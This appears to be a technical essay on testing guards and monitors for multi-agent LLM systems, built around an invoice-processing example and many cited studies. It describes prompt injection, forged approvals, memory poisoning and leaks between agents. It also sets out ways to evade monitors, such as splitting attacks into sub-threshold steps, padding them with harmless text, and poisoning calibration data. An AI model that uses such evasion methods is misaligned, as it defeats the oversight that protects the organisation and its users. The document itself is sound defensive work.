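A guard that inspects every incoming invoice can have a high block rate and still leave the system open to attack. Malicious text might arrive in a supplier record that someone edited last month, or in a message from one agent to another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, in tests of a six-agent system, attacks succeeded 19% of the time through the user's input and 31% of the time through messages between agents, which a filter on the system's inputs does not inspect.

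Yang and colleagues conclude that protecting one point does not close the whole attack path. An attacker needs only one route around the guard, and a block rate measured at the entrance applies only to attacks that enter there.

Stopping an attack also doesn't undo what it has already changed. Suppose a planted instruction gets the database agent to replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's, and the guard then blocks the payment. The company records a blocked attack. When a genuine invoice arrives from the same supplier the next day, the payment agent sends the money to the attacker. Yang and colleagues note that such effects can survive in memories, files, credentials and newly started agents. Recovery means finding these remnants, repairing or revoking them, and checking that the system is secure again.

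Later agents can't be relied on to fix a bad result. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports 1,080 attack runs in which later review stages corrected the result too rarely to count as a meaningful defence. A tester who resets the system after every run would miss a wrong payment made the next day. The company could instead process a few clean invoices after each blocked attack, without resetting the system, and count the runs that go wrong.

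### Two guards that miss the same attacks

Adding a second guard stops more attacks only if it catches some that the first misses. Suppose one guard checks incoming invoices, another checks outgoing emails, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss only 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the joint miss rate stays at 10%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the formula for the cases in between. With miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a correlation ρ between the two guards' misses, the share of attacks that both miss is

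$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For two guards that each miss 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both guards miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.30 | 3.7% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The two middle values come from a real test. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven layers of defence against jailbreaks. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs of layers that could be compared. Much of the correlation between different kinds of layer disappeared once the attacks were grouped by difficulty.

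Differences in difficulty alone can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose 20% of attacks are hard and the rest are easy. Each guard catches every easy attack and misses half of the hard ones, and their misses among the hard attacks are independent. Each guard then misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss a quarter of the hard ones, or 5% of all attacks, which gives a correlation of 0.44. The second guard is still worth having because it halves the number of missed attacks. But an attacker who has learned to write hard attacks will get past both guards 25% of the time, far above the 1% that the company would get by multiplying the two guards' overall miss rates.

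Guards built on language models may share more than a difficulty with the same attacks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39. The effective number of independent votes among *k* judges with mean correlation ρ̄ is

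$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}\approx 2.2.$$

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. With errors this correlated, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

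Using models from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more correlated. None of these three studies tested guards against attacks, and people disagreed on many of Kohli's items, so the exact correlations may not apply to the invoice system, but they are a good reason not to assume that errors are independent.

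The reliable way for the company to find attacks that both guards miss is to send the same known attacks through each guard and count how many get past both. Looking for disagreements between the guards in daily use won't reveal these misses because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, shared, consistent errors leave no contradiction to detect.

A test of the two guards together should also include legitimate work. If each guard wrongly stops 2% of legitimate invoices, together they stop between 2% and 4%. Correlation helps here, because the total is lower when both guards stop the same invoices. This range assumes that the guards don't affect each other's input, but in practice one guard may alter the text before the next one reads it.

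In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an agent with four defences in sequence completed only 5% of its legitimate tasks. Of 38 failures, 30 came from accumulated blocks or from one defence interfering with another, for instance by paraphrasing words that the next one relied on. Adapters that preserved the necessary information raised completion to 35%, which is still too low for most purposes.

### Leaks that never reach the output

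The invoice company's leakage rate of 1% covers confirmation emails. *AgentLeak* measured how much leakage such a rate can leave out. Its 1,000 scenarios are set in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each has a store of private data, typically with 29 fields, of which the task requires about three. A leak occurs when any other field appears in a channel where the scenario does not allow it. *AgentLeak* tested five models on the scenarios, each as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

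| Where private data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The two-agent system leaked less in its final outputs than the single-agent system, although according to the paper, a more structured prompt may explain part of the improvement. But when leaks in messages and memory are also counted, the two-agent system leaked in many more runs.

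In 2,076 runs, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. That is 41.7% of all runs, although the paper describes it as the share of violations that output-only audits miss. Because only 68.9% of runs leaked at all, an audit of final outputs would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. The output was clean despite an internal leak in 62.4% of healthcare runs but only 24.6% of corporate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of outputs and 28.1% of messages, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% of outputs and 96.2% of messages.

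These rates reflect how freely the agents share data more than they reflect the effect of attacks. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak attacker and 66.3% with a strong one. *AgentLeak* nevertheless reports an attack success rate of 79.9%, because it counts any leak during an attack as a success. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) avoids this problem by subtracting the rate of violations in matched runs without an attack. A rough application of this correction to *AgentLeak* leaves at most about 11 percentage points that the attacks could have caused.

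A guard on the final output can widen the gap between output leakage and internal leakage. In a smaller set of scenarios without attacks, a filter cut output leakage from 48% to 1%, but internal leakage stayed at 31%. A scorecard limited to outputs would make this defence look almost perfect. When the researchers applied similar filtering to messages and memory in 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

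The exact figures have limits because all the models are now old, the systems had only two agents, and a language model found 82% of the leaks. Most of those were paraphrases that a search for exact values would miss. In a separate check, that language model overlooked 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 27.2% and 68.8%.

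### When an internal disclosure counts as harm

It is less clear that all of these leaks matter. Suppose the database agent sends a supplier's full record to the payment agent, which needs only the account number. Both agents belong to the company, and nobody outside sees the message. *AgentLeak* separates three things that could be at issue:

- The agents break a rule that they should share only what the task requires.
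- The extra copy creates a risk, because a compromised agent or a badly protected log could expose it later.
- An unauthorised person or company actually receives the data.

*AgentLeak* reports rates of rule-breaking and states that not every case is an actual breach. A company that trusts all its agents and protects its logs might accept the extra copy. A hospital may not have that choice, since data-protection law can require it to limit internal sharing too. The 68.8% is therefore a serious figure for a certificate about data minimisation, but it would be misleading as the chance that an outsider obtains private data.

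How much sharing a task requires is also a matter of judgement. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a project manager's agent that asks for staff costs. A total is enough, but the agent holding the data may add names and salaries. Across 1,488 exchanges, they found that agents told to trust each other more completed more tasks but also disclosed more than necessary. Their strictest measure counts the disclosure of any sensitive item, which they describe as a conservative upper bound.

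A tester can deal with this by writing down, before the test, which agent may receive which data. In the invoice system, the payment agent might be allowed to receive nothing from the database except the account number of the supplier it is paying. The company could then report separate leakage rates for data that leaves the company and data that reaches the wrong agent, since a combined rate would hide the difference in harm.

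### Safe actions and bypassed reviews

Counting only harmful actions can also hide an attack's effects. Safin and colleagues ran two attacks on their pipeline, each with and without authorization checks at the executor. The first used the forged approval in a retrieved document. The second, which they call memory poisoning, replaced the validator, the agent that reviews requests, with a compromised routine that approved everything.

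| Attack | Authorization checks | Unsafe actions executed | Safe tasks blocked | Reviews bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Compromised validator | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The forged approval led to no unsafe actions, but it made the validator reject so many safe tasks that the pipeline blocked 59.3% of them when the checks were off. An attacker trying to disrupt the work would have succeeded more often than not. The rate was lower with the checks on, but the difference is probably due to chance, because the checks can stop tasks the validator has approved but cannot reverse its rejections.

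The last column is Safin and colleagues' judgment bypass rate, the share of unsafe tasks under attack in which the validator's review was skipped or overridden. With the authorization checks on, neither attack led to unsafe actions. The bypass rate shows that the validator rejected every unsafe task in the document attack, while only the authorization checks prevented unsafe actions in the other attack. A company that saw only that both attacks led to zero unsafe actions might think the checks were optional.

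Safin and colleagues replaced the validator themselves, so the 100% bypass rate describes what the rest of the system does once the validator has failed, not how easily an attacker can fool a validator. They also gave the attacker the secret key that signs approvals. Signature checks alone then stopped nothing, and all the protection came from an independent list of permitted actions.

That list originally copied the labels used to score the test, so the zero showed only that the executor enforced the list. A second list, written without the labels, gave the same result. But the same team wrote both lists, and the test had only 24 unsafe tasks. If the 24 successes were independent, they would support an upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate. As with other enforced rules, the better evidence is that the executor checks the list regardless of the validator's output.

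Safin and colleagues then added an observer, an extra model call that removes forged approvals before the validator reads them. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The bypass rate rose from zero to 4.2% (three of 72 trials) because the validator, now less strict, approved some unsafe tasks. The authorization checks stopped all three. The forged approvals were easy to spot, so a subtler attack might get past the observer more often.

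Zhu and colleagues likewise separate what an agent requests from what the system executes. When an approval lacked valid signatures, Nemotron still requested the forbidden action in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%. The tool executed none of these requests because it automatically rejects invalid signatures. This result does not apply to approvals that are properly signed but false. In a separate test, Llama requested the forbidden action every time once the attacker controlled enough signers, and the tool always executed it.

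### Rates for each stage

A tester can avoid many of these problems by reporting how often an attack passes each stage. Yang and colleagues recommend this when a claim concerns attacks that spread between agents, and they advise choosing the stages to suit the attack. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) does this for false memories planted in an agent:

$$\text{end-to-end success}=\text{injection rate}\times\text{retrieval rate}\times\text{use rate}.$$

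The agent has to store the false memory, retrieve it later and then act on it. The retrieval rate covers only memories the agent stored, and the use rate covers only those it also retrieved. Because these rates are conditional on the earlier stages, multiplying the rates for all three stages is valid even if the stages are not independent.

Suppose the invoice company sends 600 new attack invoices through its system, with the guard checking only outgoing emails.

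| Stage | Attacks that reached it | Attacks that passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader repeats the planted request | 600 | 300 | 50% | 46% to 54% |
| Database agent fetches the records | 300 | 60 | 20% | 16% to 25% |
| Guard lets the email out | 60 | 6 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Whole run | 600 | 6 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.2% |

The leakage rate is still 1%, but the guard missed one in ten of the attacks that reached it. Most of the protection came from two language models that happened not to follow the planted text. If an attacker found wording that both models always followed, the leakage rate would rise to 10%, even if the guard worked as well as before.

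Alpay and Alpay derive a similar bound for a single agent. Let *q* be the share of attacks in which the forbidden text still reaches the model after filtering, *p* the chance that the model then proposes a forbidden action, and δ the chance that it does so without seeing the text. If a final check misses at most a share *r* of the proposed violations, then

$$\text{risk of a forbidden action}\le r\,\bigl(q\,p+(1-q)\,\delta\bigr).$$

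The value of *r* has to come from violations that the model actually proposes. A final check that misses 10% of all attacks may miss far more of those that have already fooled the model, for the same reason that two guards can miss the same attacks. Alpay and Alpay tested only very small models and searched for exact marker words. They warn that finding no violation does not certify that an agent is secure.

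Reporting by stage requires more tests, because few attacks reach the last stage. In the invoice example, only one attack in ten reached the guard. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses less than 5% of the attacks that reach it, testers would need 59 such attacks without a miss, which would take about 590 invoices. Showing that it misses less than 1% would take about 3,000 invoices.

Each run also requires several model calls. In the experiment where agents could rewrite messages, Zhu and colleagues needed 20,160 calls for 2,880 runs, which covered only 30 tasks. The company could save money by writing suspicious emails itself and giving them directly to the guard, much as Safin and colleagues began one of their tests with a compromised validator. But these emails may differ from those a real attack would produce after passing through two agents.

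Someone also has to decide which stage each attack reached. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) notes that knowing a run contained an attack does not show at which action a guard had enough evidence to stop it. Hagag and colleagues used language models to sort runs by stage and manually corrected the errors they found, but still disagreed with 7% of the results in a later spot check. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a program that reconstructs an attack's path from an agent's logs. The program recovered about 90% of the path on average, so even a dedicated tool would place some attacks at the wrong stage.

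A complete log may not show why the failure happened either. Yang and colleagues' audit includes 20 evaluations that examine full records of a run, but only one of them reports which events depended on which others. Even when these dependencies are known, Yang and colleagues advise repeating the run with one step changed to confirm that the step mattered.

Detailed records can also expose private data. Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor that covers more of the system may concentrate sensitive data in one place. In a smaller *AgentLeak* test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private data appeared in the system logs in 85% of scenarios. If the invoice company logs every message to measure leakage between agents, it should treat the log as another channel and test who can read it.

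## How is the threshold for halting a run chosen?

The invoice company's guard stops 98% of attacks and 2% of legitimate runs, but only at its current setting. Most guards score how suspicious something looks and halt the run when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false halts but more missed attacks, and lowering it does the opposite. The same guard can therefore produce many pairs of block and false-positive rates, and whoever sets the threshold decides which pair is reported.

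### From evidence to a score

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) built a guard that reads the messages travel-planning agents send each other. It passes each message to a language model, which returns a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of five kinds of attack. The guard flags the message if the score for prompt injection is at least 0.70 or any other score is at least 0.50.

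Some attacks only become visible over several steps. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to that folder. Each step looks routine, but together they publish the file. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, describe a guard that scores each action before the agent takes it, using a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the run. One score estimates the danger of the action itself. Another estimates whether risk is building up, and the guard averages it over past steps in two ways. It then combines the three numbers with a "noisy-or", whose usual form is

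$$S = 1-\prod_i (1-w_i\,p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is a score and $w_i$ its weight. With weights of 1 and scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.62. Three weak signs can thus halt a run that none of them would halt alone. But two of the three numbers are averages of the same score, so the formula can count the same evidence twice, and 0.62 doesn't mean a 62% chance of an attack.

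How a guard combines its evidence also affects the trade-off. Gosmar and Dahl added four keyword rules and a check for suspicious behaviour to their guard, which then flagged a message if any component did. With the model Gemma 4 12B, the expanded guard caught no more attacks and flagged 27 more of the 500 benign messages. With Qwen3 8B, it caught 59 more attacks and flagged 47 more benign messages.

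### Default thresholds

The simplest choice is to keep the thresholds that come with the guard. Gosmar and Dahl did this in their main test, which used 500 attacks and 500 benign messages, all synthetic. Gemma 4 flagged 83.8% of the attacks and Qwen3 only 43.4%.

Qwen3 might have failed to recognise the attacks or just given them lower scores. To find out which, Gosmar and Dahl split the messages in half. They used one half to find a factor by which to multiply all the default thresholds and tested the new thresholds on the other half. The factor for Qwen3 was 0.60, which lowered the threshold for prompt injection from 0.70 to 0.42 and the others from 0.50 to 0.30.

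| Model and thresholds | Attacks flagged (of 267) | Benign messages flagged (of 244) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, default | 227 (85.0%) | 24 (9.8%) | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4, default × 0.43 | 239 (89.5%) | 34 (13.9%) | 0.89 |
| Qwen3, default | 106 (39.7%) | 4 (1.6%) | 0.56 |
| Qwen3, default × 0.60 | 184 (68.9%) | 10 (4.1%) | 0.80 |

Most of the gap between the models disappeared, so Qwen3's main problem was the scale of its scores. A company that replaces the model inside its guard but keeps the old threshold could lose half of its block rate in the same way.

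The new thresholds are the ones with the highest F1, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks caught. Like precision, F1 depends on how common attacks are, and here they made up about half the messages. If only one message in 100 were an attack, Qwen3's F1 would be 0.26 with the default thresholds and 0.24 with the new ones, so choosing the higher F1 would mean keeping the default. The improvement from 0.56 to 0.80 on these messages therefore doesn't show which thresholds are better in use.

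### Weighing the costs

A company that knows its costs can calculate the threshold directly. Let *p* be the probability that a run is an attack, given the evidence so far, *c* the cost of a false halt and *m* the cost of a missed attack. Halting the run costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and letting it continue costs *pm*. Halting is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

If a false halt costs $50 and a missed attack costs $50,000, the guard should halt a run when the probability of an attack exceeds 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1%. It should halt even a run that is 99.8% likely to be legitimate, because 1,000 false halts cost as much as one missed attack.

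The rule needs a probability, which also depends on how common attacks are. The same rule in terms of odds is

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times \text{LR} > \frac{c}{m},$$

where π is the share of runs that are attacks. LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is in an attack run than in a legitimate one. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, the guard should halt when the evidence is about ten times as likely in an attack. During a campaign in which one run in 100 is an attack, it should halt every run unless the evidence is at least ten times as likely in a legitimate one. The 0.1% threshold is the same in both cases, but the guard needs far less evidence to reach it during the campaign.

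The likelihood ratio can also help a company choose between two thresholds. Lowering Qwen3's thresholds caught another 29.2% of attacks and flagged another 2.5% of benign messages, a ratio of about 12. If every flag halted a run, the change would be worth making at these costs with one attack in 10,000, which requires a ratio of 10, but not with one in 20,000, which requires 20. But the estimate of 12 depends on six extra false alarms, so the true ratio could easily be below 10. Gosmar and Dahl made many of the benign messages deliberately difficult, which probably makes false alarms look more common than they would be in ordinary use.

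A guard that can respond in several ways needs several thresholds. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible responses of a generative model's filter by priority and gives each one a budget for its average cost. Suppose that blocking an invoice costs the company $500, referring it to a person costs $50, and the company will spend an average of $1 per invoice on each response. The guard can then block up to 0.2% of invoices and refer up to another 2%. The method first makes the blocking threshold as strict as its budget permits, then sets the referral threshold for the remaining invoices. The budgets count correct halts as well as false ones, so a wave of attacks would put the company over budget.

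### The alarm unit

Many developers don't know how much harm a missed attack would do, so they set a limit on false alarms instead, such as 5%. They then have to decide what the 5% is a share of. The alarm unit is whatever one alarm disrupts, such as a message, an action, a run or a whole user task. If a guard checks every message but one alarm stops the whole run, the alarm unit is the run.

Gao shows how much the false-alarm rate per run can differ from the rate per message. As with repeated attacks, if a safe run has *n* independent messages and each has probability *p* of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is $1-(1-p)^n$.

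| Messages in a run | False alarms per run at 5% per message | Rate per message needed for 5% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 0.3% |

In practice, alarms are seldom independent. Gao points out that without independence, the rate per run can lie anywhere between *p* and *np* (or 100%, if *np* is larger). In a second test by Gosmar and Dahl, with conversations of seven to 12 messages, their check for suspicious behaviour flagged 22.5% of benign messages. If these false alarms had been independent, they would have affected about nine in ten benign conversations. Instead they affected half, the 25 in which someone repeated a question for a legitimate reason. More tests of single messages would not have revealed this, so a developer who loses a whole run to a false alarm has to measure false alarms by the run.

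The right unit also depends on whether the system retries a task. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo cases that an agent attempted up to ten times, and recalibrated them for different numbers of attempts. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a monitor that reads the visible text caught five of 14 attacks when each case had one attempt, and two of 38 when each case had ten. More attempts give a safe case more chances to raise an alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. A detection rate for single attempts may therefore not apply to a system that retries, although these samples are small.

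### Meeting a false-alarm budget

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from the scores of safe runs, without assuming how those scores are distributed. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a monitor that predicts whether an agent will fail its task. For WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Huang and colleagues had 136 successful runs for calibration and a false-alarm budget of 10%. An attack guard can use the same procedure, with legitimate runs in place of successful ones.

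1. Score each of the 136 runs at every step, using a monitor that was not trained on them.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run, because an alarm at any step counts as an alarm for the run.
3. Sort the 136 scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate the position of the cutoff: (136 + 1) × 0.9 = 123.3, which rounds up to 124.
5. Set the threshold just above the 124th score, so that at most 12 of the calibration runs would raise an alarm.

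If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 136, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 137 places in the combined order. The chance that it exceeds the 124th calibration score is therefore at most 13/137, or 9.5%, which is within the budget.

This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare it with a stricter kind. If *R* is the true false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold and ε is the budget, the two guarantees are

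$$\mathbb{E}[R]\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(R\le\varepsilon)\ge 1-\delta.$$

With 100 safe calibration runs and a 10% false-alarm budget, the average guarantee allows nine runs to lie above the threshold. About 45% of thresholds set this way would have a true false-alarm rate above 10%, but the others would have rates low enough to keep the average within the budget. Gao uses the second guarantee with 95% confidence, which allows only four of the 100 runs to lie above the threshold. This raises the threshold, so the monitor will also miss more attacks.

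The stricter guarantee also needs more data. Under the zero-failure rule, it needs at least 59 independent safe runs for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget, while the average guarantee needs only 19 and 9. The 23 safe task templates that were too few for Gao's procedure would therefore have been enough for an average guarantee at either budget.

Under either guarantee, the false-alarm rate in a particular test can still exceed the budget. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Huang and colleagues set PrefixGuard's budget at 10% and measured average false-alarm rates between 10.8% and 13.1% for six versions of the monitor. All six versions used the same calibration runs, so one unlucky draw of those runs may explain all six results.

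Calibration can also leave a monitor unable to raise any alerts. Huang and colleagues compared their main monitor, a neural network, with simpler ones that assign each moment of a run to one of a few states, each with a fixed risk. They trained one kind of simple monitor 48 times with different settings and starting points, and 25 of the resulting monitors raised no alert on any test run. This happened because too many successful runs passed through the highest-risk state. In a similar set of monitors for WebArena, between 15 and 62 of the 136 successful runs reached that state, but the budget allowed only 12 alarms, so the threshold had to be above the highest possible score.

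A guard that rates risk from 1 to 5 could easily become silent in the same way, because many legitimate runs may share the top rating. A scale with more possible scores can help. When Huang and colleagues went from about a dozen states to around a hundred on another benchmark, the number of silent monitors fell from 13 to 1 out of 24.

Schirmer and colleagues also limit missed detections by calibrating the threshold on unsafe runs. For security, this guarantee is weaker than a limit on false alarms, because attackers adapt to the guard and honest suppliers don't.

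### High ranking scores and missed attacks

A limit on false alarms does not guarantee that the guard will catch any particular share of attacks. Researchers often summarize a detector's quality with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a guard uses only one, usually set to give a low false-alarm rate.

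If 8% of harmless runs score higher than every attack and the other 92% score lower than every attack, the AUROC is 0.92. But to keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold must lie among the scores of the top 8% of harmless runs. That is above every attack's score, so the guard catches no attacks.

Gao found nearly this result in a real test. The monitor read the internal activations of a small Qwen model just after the agent had encountered a planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Its AUROC for individual attempts was 0.922. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. At 10%, it detected four. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore calls the test insufficient, but zero detections in 38 cases are still hard to reconcile with a true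 detection rate above 8%.

Two other monitors in the same test caught more than half of the attacks when set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but their actual false-alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The guarantee no longer applies when the distributions differ. Lin and colleagues saw the same effect when they reused DreamGuard's thresholds on another benchmark and its false-positive rate rose from 3.7% to 29.4%.

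Even when the overall false-alarm rate stays within its limit, one group of users may receive most of the alarms. At the 5% setting, Gao's monitor of visible text raised false alarms in 2.7% of safe cases overall but in 14.3% of those in the simulated Slack workspace. An invoice guard might stop foreign suppliers' invoices far more often than other invoices.

Gao doesn't conclude that such monitors always fail. In a test that predicted whether a model would refuse a request, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.935 caught 71.9% of refusals at the 5% setting, with 2.4% false alarms. Gao also retrained one monitor for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. A developer who chose between the two versions by AUROC would have kept the one that did worse at that setting. This result was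 exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

### Rules that follow the run

A fixed threshold looks at each score separately. A sequential rule adds up the evidence as the run unfolds. Schirmer and colleagues tested one called e-valuator, which compares how well two explanations fit the scores so far:

$$M_t=\frac{\Pr(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{unsafe run})}{\Pr(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{safe run})}.$$

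The rule halts a run when $M_t$ reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm budget. For a budget of 5%, the threshold is 20. Suppose the first, second, fourth and fifth messages in a run are each three times as likely in an attack as in a legitimate run, and the third is half as likely. $M_t$ goes from 3 to 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5, so the rule halts the run at the fifth message, although no single message was very suspicious.

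The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory. In a safe run, $M_t$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long they play. The 5% limit therefore covers the whole run, and the developer doesn't need to know the run's length in advance.

In practice, developers have to estimate the two probabilities from past runs, which makes the guarantee only approximate. In one experiment by Schirmer and colleagues, on math problems that a Mistral model had solved step by step, this version of e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit at both the 5% and 10% settings. A second version, which calibrates its alarm level on the highest value of $M_t$ in each safe run, stayed within the limit.

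The sequential rules detected more of the wrong solutions than a fixed threshold did, but later. The fixed threshold raised its alarms about halfway through. In two tests with harmful text, the fixed threshold was again faster, and each approach caught more harmful cases than the other in one test. None of these experiments involved agents that use tools, so they don't show which rule is better for the invoice system, but they suggest that a developer should try a fixed threshold first.

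The quality of the underlying score mattered more than the choice of rule. With a budget of about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of the Mistral model's wrong solutions when a separate model scored each step, but only about half when they used the Mistral model's own confidence.

An attacker may also be able to exploit a sequential rule by putting harmless text between the suspicious steps, because every message that looks more typical of legitimate runs lowers the ratio. A fixed threshold doesn't have this weakness, but an attacker can get around it by splitting the attack into steps that each stay below it.

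### What a halt costs

The harm a halt causes depends on when it happens. Suppose the payment agent has made the transfer, and the guard then stops the confirmation email. The supplier has the money, but the company's records may still show the invoice as unpaid. If someone restarts the run, the payment agent may pay a second time. If the guard had halted the run before the transfer, the payment would only have been late.

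The company can allow for this by using different thresholds at different steps. Before the transfer, a false halt costs $50 and a missed attack costs $50,000, so the threshold is 0.1%. Suppose that after the transfer, sorting out a halted run takes $500 of staff time, and the only remaining danger is an email that could leak data worth $5,000. The threshold is then 500 / 5,500, or about 9%.

A halt also has to come in time. The guard that Gosmar and Dahl tested receives copies of messages and can't stop their delivery. On a laptop, Gemma 4 took an average of 9.5 seconds to inspect each message, long enough for a payment to go out. DreamGuard, which ran on much more powerful hardware, checks each action before the agent takes it, in about 0.025 seconds. But it can't suggest a safe alternative, so a false alarm still interrupts the task.

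Some alarms come too late because the evidence they rely on appears late in the run. One of the simple detectors that Huang and colleagues used for comparison flagged every failed run in three benchmarks, but on average with only 4% to 8% of the run left, or one to two steps in a run of 25. A high detection rate is of little use if the harmful action usually happens before the alarm.

Attackers can also cause halts on purpose. If each halted invoice costs $50 to review, someone who sends the company 1,000 invoices full of suspicious phrases does $50,000 of damage without getting past the guard. The damage is greater if the guard responds to an alarm by shutting out an agent. In the system that Gosmar and Dahl propose, a coordinator can quarantine an agent that appears to misbehave. If the document reader repeats an attacker's text and the coordinator quarantines the reader, the company can't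 process any invoices.

An attacker can use harmless invoices to raise the threshold. Suppose the company recalibrates every month on 136 recent invoices that turned out to be legitimate, with a budget of 10%. If 13 of them come from the attacker and contain strange but harmless text with very high scores, they take up the top 13 places, including the 124th-lowest score. The new threshold lies above that score, so a real attack that scores slightly lower would pass the guard. The company can reduce this risk by limiting how many calibration runs come from any one sender.

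### Reviewers who stop reading

The cost rule assumes that a halt prevents the harm. If the guard passes halted runs to a person, this is true only when that person recognises the attack. Let *r* be the share of halted attacks that the reviewer catches. The rule becomes

$$p > \frac{c}{c+r\,m}.$$

With the same costs as before, the threshold is 0.1% if the reviewer catches every attack and about 1% if the reviewer catches one in ten. A low threshold can produce so many false alarms that reviewers stop reading them, which reduces *r*. A higher threshold sends reviewers fewer attacks, but they may catch more overall.

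Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of fatigue among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The 3% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests may well be harmless. But 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, so those users aren't reviewing anything.

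Auto mode uses a classifier to decide which actions can go ahead without approval. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions, and the blog gu-log (2026) gives the results for its first stage and for the full system.

| | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses in 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
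| Misses in 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system raises about one twentieth as many false alarms as the first stage alone but misses about three times as many harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 were a data theft, the full system would still be the better choice unless a missed theft did more than about 20,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The 0.4% false-positive rate is per action, but users experience the guard over a whole session. If false alarms were independent, a session with 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team reports that roughly 10% of its sessions included a denial. Some of those denials were presumably correct, so the 10% isn't a false-positive rate, but it is a better guide than 0.4% to how often auto mode interrupts someone's work.

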